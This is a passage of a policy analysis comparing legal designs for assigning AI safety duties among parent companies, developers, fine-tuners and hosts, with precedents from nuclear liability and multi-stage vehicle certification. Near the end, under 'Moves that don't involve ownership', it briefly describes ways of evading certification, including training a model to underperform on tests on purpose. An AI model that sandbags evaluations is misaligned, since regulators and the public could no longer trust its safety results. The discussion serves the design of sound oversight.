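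These explanations don't easily account for one of Lee and Bansal's findings. When the parent's home state had weak environmental rules, a polluting site was about as likely to belong to the parent as to a lower subsidiary. When the home state had strict rules, the likelihood that a polluting site belonged to a given subsidiary rose with each step away from the parent. Avoiding liability is probably part of the reason, but the association doesn't prove it, as the Strategic Management Society cautions.

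Companies occasionally admit that they separate their businesses to limit liability. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a report that the tobacco company Philip Morris created its holding company "to better insulate each business" from liabilities that arose elsewhere in the group. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) describes how other companies moved environmental liabilities out of the group altogether, into separate companies that did not have enough capital to meet them.

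### Making oil drillers buy insurance

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage that exceeded their own assets. Insurers based premiums on a driller's ability to pay and safety record, according to the American Economic Association.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small drillers' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their output fell. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive drilling stopped, possibly because its social cost had exceeded its benefit. These results are what Shavell's theory predicts when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. However, the study compares small firms with large ones, not subsidiaries with independent companies.

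The amount of cover also matters. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Fueling Failure*, examined large oil and gas companies that went bankrupt between 2018 and 2020. The drillers among them had bought $281 million in environmental bonds, less than a fifth of the $1.6 billion they expected to owe. Bankrupt companies often have little left to make up the difference. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," the lawyer Kelli Norfleet said of such cases in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

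Higher financial requirements may be difficult to meet. When New Mexico considered new requirements for wells, Emerick (2025) questioned in *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* whether they were practical for the companies that sell bonds and insurance.

### Should shareholders pay?

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed a more radical solution. If a company couldn't pay the people it had injured, each shareholder would pay a share of the unpaid damages in proportion to its stake. Banks and other lenders can protect themselves by contract, so they would still have no claim on shareholders.

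If L could pay only $50 million of a $300 million award, P would owe the other $250 million as L's sole owner. If P had sold 51% to the six friendly funds, P would owe $122.5 million and each fund would owe $21.25 million. P would have no 50% threshold to evade. P could still sell shares to buyers with little money, and shareholders who went bankrupt would leave part of the damages unpaid.

Critics replied that victims could not realistically collect from thousands of shareholders in different states and countries. The objection is strong for a publicly traded company, but not for a subsidiary with one owner. Sceptics have also asked where all the uncompensated victims are. Part of the answer is that taxpayers sometimes bear the loss. Akey and Appel mention three bankrupt companies that faced clean-up claims of $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion and $2.1 billion, of which the US government recovered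 only a fraction.

LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, would hold liable whoever actually controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act. Victims could usually enforce this liability in a single lawsuit, and P could not escape it by selling L between a reckless release and the resulting accident. The drawback is that the parties would dispute who had control.

A narrower option is to end limited liability only within corporate groups. Hansmann and Kraakman report that Leebron and Blumberg took roughly this position. It has a good economic rationale, because limited liability lets ordinary investors buy shares in many companies without supervising them, but a parent like P can already supervise its subsidiary.

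### How an AI laboratory differs from a chemical plant

With $50 million in assets and insurance, L would bear at most 5% of a $1 billion loss. The problem is much smaller for a group as valuable as OpenAI, provided victims can collect from the companies that hold its wealth.

L's most valuable assets, its weights and researchers, are unusually easy to move. When a single-ship company goes bankrupt, its owner still loses a tanker, but P could copy L's weights to a sister company and offer L's researchers jobs there, leaving victims to sue a company with little of value. Courts can reverse some transfers that cheat creditors, but they would have to decide what the weights were worth and could not order the researchers to return.

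P could also take out L's cash. Van 't Veld and colleagues argue that a company at risk of bankruptcy serves its shareholders best by paying out spare money before an accident. A capital rule for AI would therefore have to make L hold money that it could not pay out, and count the weights for little or nothing toward the requirement.

Reputation might make P more careful. Few people know who owns a particular tanker, but if L's model caused a disaster, customers might also avoid P's other products. Evidence from the chemical industry is discouraging, however. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales studied internal documents from DuPont, one of the most respected American companies, and concluded that it had polluted as a rational choice. Liability, regulation and reputation had all failed to deter it. The increase in pollution after Bestfoods was also largest among subsidiaries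 of publicly traded companies, which one might expect to care most about their image.

Harm from AI may also appear sooner than harm in the industries Ringleb and Wiggins studied. A cyberattack can do its damage within hours, so L may still exist when the victims sue. That would make it harder to escape liability by closing the company, though investigators would still have to trace the attack to L's model.

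A study like Akey and Appel's would be hard to do for AI. Chemical plants report their emissions in pounds every year, but AI developers have no equally simple measure of harm to report, and there are too few frontier developers for a reliable comparison. Fine-tuners would be a better subject. Researchers could run the same safety tests on models from thinly funded subsidiaries and from companies with more to lose, to see whether the subsidiaries' models did worse.

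## Which ways of assigning duties would work best for AI?

No single rule would work well, because each of the main candidates has a weakness that companies could exploit. The best combination would make every company that trains or changes a model certify its own work, make hosts monitor their users, and make parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries.

Legislators have five main options. They could make one developer responsible for the whole chain, give each task to the company able to do it, require a certificate at each stage, extend the developer's duties to its corporate group, or make all the companies responsible and let them divide the work by contract.

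### One responsible developer

Under this rule, L owes every safety duty for its model, including versions that other companies have changed, and pays for any catastrophe the model causes. P, T and H owe nothing to the regulator or to victims, although L can impose conditions on T in its licence.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American reactor operators strictly liable for nuclear accidents and combined private and public insurance, with the federal government as a backstop. International nuclear agreements channel claims to the operator, so victims don't have to prove fault or work out which supplier made a faulty part. One of them, the Paris Convention, provides for at least €1.5 billion of cover: €700 million from private insurance, €500 million at national level and €300 million from member countries jointly.

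*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similar rules for frontier AI. L would be liable even if it had been careful, but only up to a cap, and victims could not sue anyone else. The cap lets an insurer work out its largest possible loss, and exclusive liability means only one company needs a policy. Under Price-Anderson, the cap equals the most insurance the nuclear industry can buy, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The AI proposal would make insurance compulsory and set the cap well above what a developer could pay by itself. If the cap were $1 billion, L would need about $950 million more cover than it has now.

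Reed and colleagues object that placing the whole burden on one company makes it liable for things it can neither know about nor control. L can't see T's training data or H's traffic. Supporters could reply that L can demand tests and logs from its licensees, and that it will choose them carefully if it has to pay for their mistakes. That is a good reply when L licenses its model privately to one company, but not once L has published its weights.

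The comparison with nuclear power is also awkward because nuclear law channels liability to the company that runs the reactor, not the one that designed it. H runs the model, and L is closer to the designer. The proposal chooses the developer on the assumption that it can prevent a catastrophe at the lowest cost. This is plausible if the danger comes from knowledge that L trained into the model, but much less so if T removed the safeguards. T would also have little reason to test its version if L always paid for the harm.

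*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) would limit exclusive liability to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents outside product liability. Insurers and developers might still argue about which incidents qualify.

### Each task to the company that can do it

A task-by-task law would assign each duty to a role. L would test the original model and tell T what it found. T would test its own version. Every company with a copy of the weights would guard them, and H would monitor users and cut off those who misuse the model. Whoever saw an incident would report it. P's duties would depend on what P does. For example, if P's board approved releases, the board could not approve a model that had failed its tests.

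The EU AI Act already divides duties by role. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) explains that a business using someone else's model normally doesn't control the training data and doesn't have to document it. The business relies on the provider's documents and passes them on. The provider can't anticipate every risk of an AI agent, because some risks appear only when the agent has particular tools and works in a particular setting. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that risk management has to continue after deployment.

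This design matches how companies operate more closely than a rule that assumes one company controls everything. Cen and colleagues cite research by Widder and Nafus, who found that guidelines for responsible AI often make that assumption and don't match what engineers in the supply chain do.

But a company can choose to become less able to carry out a duty. H could stop keeping logs and then claim that it can't monitor anyone. The law can prevent this by attaching the duty to the role, so that any company selling access to the model must keep the logs needed for monitoring. A fixed list of roles has gaps too, though. If someone merged T's model with another company's, it might be unclear who should test the result.

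A public register could help regulators find the right company. Blycha and colleagues propose one that lists who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computing power to the records of what it did. They point out that naming a downstream company as the system's owner doesn't by itself make that company responsible for layers it can't control.

### A certificate at each stage

Under this rule, L certifies its model before passing it on and specifies what would make the certificate invalid. If T does none of those things, it can rely on L's certificate. Otherwise, T must test and certify whatever its changes may have affected. H may sell access only to a certified version and must certify any filters it adds. P has no duties unless it volunteers for them.

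American vehicle law has used a system like this for decades. Ford might build a chassis with an engine and a cab, and another company might turn it into an ambulance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Vehicles Manufactured in Two or More Stages* (2005), the first manufacturer must supply a document with one of three statements for each safety standard. L could make similar statements about a model.

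| Statement about the vehicle | Example | Possible equivalent for L's model |
|---|---|---|
| It will comply if nobody alters certain parts | Windscreen wipers | It refuses to help with biological weapons if nobody changes the weights |
| It will comply under certain conditions | Brakes, if the centre of gravity is no more than nine feet high | Its safeguards work if the host keeps L's filter switched on |
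| The unfinished vehicle doesn't settle the question | A crash standard for a chassis with no cab | Its safety as a medical adviser depends on the finished product |

A company in the middle of the chain must add a note if its work makes any of these statements untrue. The last manufacturer certifies the finished vehicle.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explained how responsibility is divided among a vehicle's successive manufacturers in a rule published in the Federal Register (2005). The first manufacturer is responsible for the parts it supplies "unless changed by a subsequent manufacturer", for the accuracy of its document, and for the finished vehicle to the extent that later companies followed that document.

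NHTSA gives the example of a school bus whose seats fail a safety test. If the company that installed the seats lost the special fasteners and used bolts from a hardware shop, it may not have followed the document. If the first manufacturer left out the reinforcing plates under the floor, it is responsible.

This division is harder to apply to AI. A wiper motor works the same way after someone fits an ambulance body, but T's training may remove L's safeguards. L's first kind of statement would therefore lapse as soon as T trained the model, and T would have to repeat L's tests. T would still benefit from receiving the tests and L's results, because it could compare the two versions. A company that only added a filter could keep relying on L's certificate.

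Small companies had trouble with the vehicle rules too. In 1990 a federal appeals court found a steering-column standard impracticable for companies that finished vehicles but could not rely on the first manufacturer's certificate. Most of these companies could not carry out crash tests. NHTSA eventually let later manufacturers rely on earlier certificates for all types of unfinished vehicle and gave them an extra year to meet new standards. It also created temporary exemptions from crash-test requirements, covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each small manufacturer in financial difficulty.

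Trade associations complained that the first manufacturers' documents were often so restrictive that nobody could finish a vehicle while following them. NHTSA declined to require "reasonable" conditions because the word was too vague to enforce. It expected manufacturers to write usable documents because nobody would buy a chassis that could not become a legal vehicle. L would have the same commercial incentive if T could not sell its model without a certificate.

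### A duty for the whole group

Here the law would make P responsible for L's safety duties if P owned more than half of L. A company with a smaller stake would also be responsible if it in fact controlled L. The regulator could disregard any step a company took mainly to escape the duty. L would still test and secure the model, but P would have to give L enough money and staff and would answer for L's failures. T and H would have no duties, because they are outside the group.

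A legislature could combine the Federal Reserve's approach, which uses both ownership thresholds and evidence of control, with an anti-avoidance rule from American merger law.

The clear threshold would settle most cases quickly, but companies tend to adjust whatever the law measures. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* makes this point about training compute, which is a proxy for a model's capabilities, themselves a proxy for its risk. Ownership is similarly a proxy for control. The paper also explains that an agency can update its rules faster than a legislature can change a law, but that courts can strike down an agency's rule on more grounds. The law itself should therefore contain the control test, and the agency could decide which facts create a presumption of control.

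Investors would object that they might be held responsible for engineers they don't supervise, and that this would make it harder for new laboratories to raise money. The objection is reasonable for a fund with a 10% stake but much weaker for P, which can replace L's directors. The law could also limit P's duty to giving L the money, staff and freedom to carry out its safety work.

Some parent companies might accept the duty voluntarily. Under the vehicle rules, a parent that controls the assembler and takes responsibility for meeting the standards can put its own name on the label.

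### Joint responsibility, divided by contract

Under joint responsibility, L, T and H each owe every safety duty for the version that H sells. They can agree that L will run the tests and H will watch for misuse, but the agreement binds only them, so the regulator can still penalise all three if nobody runs the tests. P has no duty unless it develops, changes or hosts the model itself.

EU product liability law already lets an injured person collect full compensation from any liable company. Vehicle recalls offer a precedent for sharing work as well as costs. The final manufacturer has ultimate responsibility for a recall, but if any company in the chain carries it out, that meets the obligation for all of them. In 2004 NHTSA proposed to decide who should act when the companies disagreed. It dropped the idea because companies nearly always settled such disagreements themselves, and the last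 significant dispute it knew of had occurred before 1990.

AI companies might not cooperate so well. Each could wait for the others to act, and L could use its bargaining power to push the most expensive tests onto T. A default rule would help with the waiting. If the contract didn't assign a task, the company closest to the user would have to do it, as the final vehicle manufacturer does.

Standard contracts could help with the bargaining. The EU AI Act provides for voluntary model terms for agreements with suppliers of high-risk systems, but the EU's AI Office had not published any by November 2026, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). A public procurement group has drafted its own clauses with the European Commission's support, partly to reduce differences in bargaining power.

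Contracts are least useful for models that anyone can download. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites a finding that 65% of models on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag. People who copy and modify models may also drop the licence terms or replace them with more permissive ones. A company at the end of such a chain can't tell what the earlier companies agreed to do, or even who they were.

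### Five moves against the five designs

Suppose the companies try five moves. P cuts its stake in L to 49%. L licenses its weights to T instead of sharing ownership with T. P leaves L with few assets. T makes a small change to the model that weakens its safeguards. H serves the model from another country.

In the table, a design "holds" if a company that can do the necessary work still has to do it after the move.

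| Move | One developer | Task by task | Certificate at each stage | Whole group | Joint responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P sells down to 49% | Holds: L still owes the duties | Holds: duties follow what P does | Holds: L must still certify | Holds if the regulator can prove who controls L | Holds: L still owes the duties |
| L licenses its weights | Partly: L answers for a copy it can't control | Holds: T must test and guard its copy | Holds: T certifies its changes | Fails: T is outside the group | Holds: L and T both owe the duties |
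| L has few assets | Fails without compulsory insurance | Partly: T and H can still do their tasks | Partly: no certificate, no sale, but L can't pay for harm | Holds: P must fund L | Partly: T and H can pay, but P doesn't |
| T weakens the safeguards | Partly: L is responsible but may not know | Holds: T must test its version | Holds: T can't rely on L's certificate | Fails: T owes nothing | Partly: someone must test, but the contract decides who |
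| H moves abroad | Partly: L can act only through contracts | Fails for monitoring, unless the law can reach H | Partly: local sellers need a certificate | Fails: H is outside the group | Partly: L and T can put pressure on H |

Selling shares threatens only the group rule, because the other designs don't depend on ownership. But ownership also lets the group rule make P pay when L can't pay in full. Suppose the model causes $300 million of damage, and L can pay $50 million, T $10 million and H $40 million. Under joint responsibility, victims would collect $100 million and P would pay nothing. Under the group rule, P would have to pay any part of an award against L that L couldn't pay.

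Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap without involving P, but P can supervise L's testing more easily than an insurer can.

A licence causes the opposite problem, because T has a copy of the model but no owner in common with L. Even a test of effective control would leave T outside the group if T changed the model without consulting L. Certification works better because T's duty depends on what T did to the model, not on how much compute it used. T's small training run would therefore count, even though it is far below the European Commission's one-third threshold.

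None of the designs deals well with a foreign host. Wang and colleagues observe that companies can easily move models from one country to another. Vehicle law relies on importers, who must bring a foreign vehicle up to American standards and label it. A French business that built a chatbot on a foreign host's service could have a similar duty to use only certified models. But people can also visit the host's website directly, in which case there is no importer.

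L and T could agree to supply only hosts that accept the law of the user's country. If H broke that promise, T could sue, but H would still have the weights. Payment companies, which pressured Civitai over models of real people, might have more influence over a foreign host than a regulator does.

### Moves that don't involve ownership

Companies can also avoid duties without selling shares or creating subsidiaries. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists lawful ways to reduce the burden of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. A company can stay outside the law's scope, qualify for an exemption or fall into a category with lighter duties. Because the Act is new, most of the examples are predictions based on similar conduct in other fields. After the EU regulated genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to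 create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

Their list includes a more elaborate version of H's move abroad, in which a company runs its AI outside the EU, has a person there read the output, and sends only that person's decision to Europe. The company could then argue that nobody in the EU had used the AI's output.

Several of the other moves would weaken certification. A developer could choose tests on which its model looks less capable, or train the model to do badly on purpose, much as Volkswagen designed cars to emit less during emissions tests. L could do either if it wrote and ran all the tests behind its certificate. Yew and colleagues recommend considering independent risk assessments, which would make this harder.

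T could change the model's behaviour without training it, by using carefully written instructions, and claim that it had modified nothing. Some vehicle businesses used a similar trick by waiting until the customer had taken possession before making changes that broke a safety standard. NHTSA could fine a business that knowingly disabled safety equipment at that point, but could not make it recall the vehicle. A certificate should therefore lapse when the model's behaviour changes substantially, whichever method T used.

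L could also describe its model's intended uses so narrowly that almost every customer would be responsible for exceeding them. This is the AI equivalent of the restrictive vehicle documents. A regulator could compare the uses L certifies with the ones it advertises, and reject a certificate that excluded most of L's customers.

Finally, L could use a large model to train a smaller one that falls below the compute threshold. If the law covered only models whose own training exceeded 10^26 operations, none of the five designs would apply to the smaller model. A law could instead treat the smaller model as a later stage of the large one, so that L had to certify it too.

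### Should the rules apply upstream or downstream?

Economists have modelled how L and T might respond to different rules. Their results suggest that a minimum safety standard for T alone is risky, but differ on whether it could make AI models less safe.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that weak safety regulation could backfire. In the simplest version of their model, a developer chooses how much safety to build in, and a fine-tuner then adds more. Safer products earn more money, which the two companies share.

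Suppose each unit of safety brings in $2 million, L and T share the revenue equally, and adding x units costs a company x² million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds half a unit. The final model has one unit of safety, and each company makes a profit of $750,000.

Now suppose the law requires T's version to have at least 0.9 units, which is less than the model already has. L can then add nothing, knowing that T must reach 0.9 anyway. L's profit rises to $900,000, T's falls to $90,000, and the final model is less safe than it was without the rule.

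If the law also applies to L, both companies can do better. Suppose L must supply 0.6 units and T must bring the total to 1.2. Each adds 0.6 units and makes $840,000, and the model is safer than before. Without the rule, neither company would have spent that much on safety, because it would have had to share the benefit. Under the rule, each can count on the other to do its part.

| Rule | L adds | T adds | Total safety | L's profit | T's profit |
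|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| T must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| L must supply 0.6 and T must reach 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | $840,000 | $840,000 |

The example fixes each company's share of revenue, but in the full model the companies bargain over it. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules that apply only to fine-tuners can still reduce safety across a wide range of settings.

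Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such effect. In Tsoy's model, several fine-tuners compete and bear the cost of accidents, so each has a level of safety it wants to reach, whatever the developer supplies. If that level is 100 and the developer supplies 30, the fine-tuner adds 70. A law requiring the fine-tuner to reach 80 changes nothing, while a law requiring 120 raises safety to 120, unless the expense makes the fine-tuner stop using the AI model.

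A rule for L alone may also have little effect on the total. If L had to supply 60, T would add only 40, and the model would still reach 100. The rule could save money, though, because L's work benefits all its customers, while each fine-tuner's work benefits only that fine-tuner. Tsoy finds that developers may invest too little in safety because they don't receive the full value of what they provide.

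The two models disagree because T responds differently when L does less safety work. In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, T adds a fixed amount of safety unless the law makes it add more, so L loses revenue by doing less. In Tsoy's model, T makes up the difference even without a law. Real fine-tuners probably don't always do this, since they may not know what L left undone.

Both models assume that a fine-tuner can only add safety, but experiments have found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, which is the problem that matters most for T. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. The models are a good reason to set standards for both L and T, but they can't be used to decide how strict those standards should be.

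*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* compares policies by how much they benefit consumers and does not measure safety. In its model of one developer and two competing fine-tuners, encouraging competition on quality always benefits consumers. Lower prices give fine-tuners less reason to improve their models, so encouraging competition on price helps consumers only when computing or preparing data is fairly expensive. Subsidies for computing help only when those costs are fairly low.

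Competition on quality also raises the developer's profit and lowers the fine-tuners' profits. Published safety certificates might have the same effect if they made it easier for customers to compare models. The developer would then have a financial reason to support certification, and the fine-tuners would have a financial reason to oppose it.

### Open models, small firms and regulators

The single-developer rule would be hardest on open models. L would have to pay for catastrophes caused by strangers who had changed its weights, so it would probably stop publishing the weights. Joint responsibility would have a similar effect, because L could not agree on a division of work with people it didn't know.

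Certification would restrict open release less. L would be responsible for the model it published, and anyone who changed the model and sold access to it would be responsible for the changed version. Researchers who only studied a model would not need a certificate. The law could still forbid L from publishing a model if tests showed that it would be very dangerous with its safeguards removed.

The certificates would have to stay with the models, and licence terms often don't. American manufacturers must attach the vehicle label so that nobody can remove it without destroying it. A regulator could get a similar result by listing certified models under their cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. H could then check in seconds whether the version it was about to sell was the one T had certified.

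Small firms would find any serious testing duty expensive. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that making some AI systems comply with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000. AI rules could reduce the cost by borrowing from the vehicle rules, which let trade associations apply for an exemption on behalf of several manufacturers and let companies test a shared design together. Fine-tuners that use the same base model could also share tests, although each would still have to run them on its own version.

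A temporary exemption for small firms is harder to defend when the base model is very dangerous. An ambulance builder that makes 50 vehicles a year can cause only limited harm, but a company with five employees could release a version of L's model that millions of people use. An exemption should therefore depend on the model's capabilities and number of users as well as the company's size.

The single-developer rule would be the least work for regulators, since only a few companies train frontier models. A group-wide duty would also require them to investigate who controls those companies. Joint responsibility would need little work in advance, but courts would have to sort through the contracts after an accident.

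Certification could create a great deal of paperwork if the regulator had to approve every model. Vehicle law avoids this by having manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator test some of them afterwards. If an AI regulator received 80,000 certificates and checked 1% of them, it would run 800 tests, which is manageable if most are automatic. The few most capable models would still need an independent check before release.

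### Combining the designs

Certification and the group-wide duty work well together. Certification covers T, which shares no owner with L, and the group-wide duty covers P, which never handles the model. Neither provides the monitoring that only H can do, so the law would also need to assign tasks to hosts.

In the example, L would test and certify its model. P would have to pay for this work and could not order a release without a certificate. T would repeat the tests on its own version. H would serve only certified versions, watch for misuse, and report serious incidents to the regulator, T and L. Responsibility for compensation could be joint, so a victim could collect from any company that had failed in its duty, and from P if L could not pay.

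Making the developer, L, solely liable to victims would not suit this arrangement, because T would then risk less by issuing a careless certificate. Legislators could still borrow compulsory insurance from nuclear law and require L to carry it, while leaving T and H open to claims.

The combination would be more complicated than any one of its parts, and each extra definition would give lawyers something else to argue over. It would also take time. NHTSA proposed its changes to the vehicle rules in 1991, but the proposal met with "virtually no support", and the agency did not finish the changes until 2005. AI certification could not begin without agreed tests. A duty on parent companies could come much sooner, because California and New York already define affiliates and would only have to extend the developer's duties to the controlling company.
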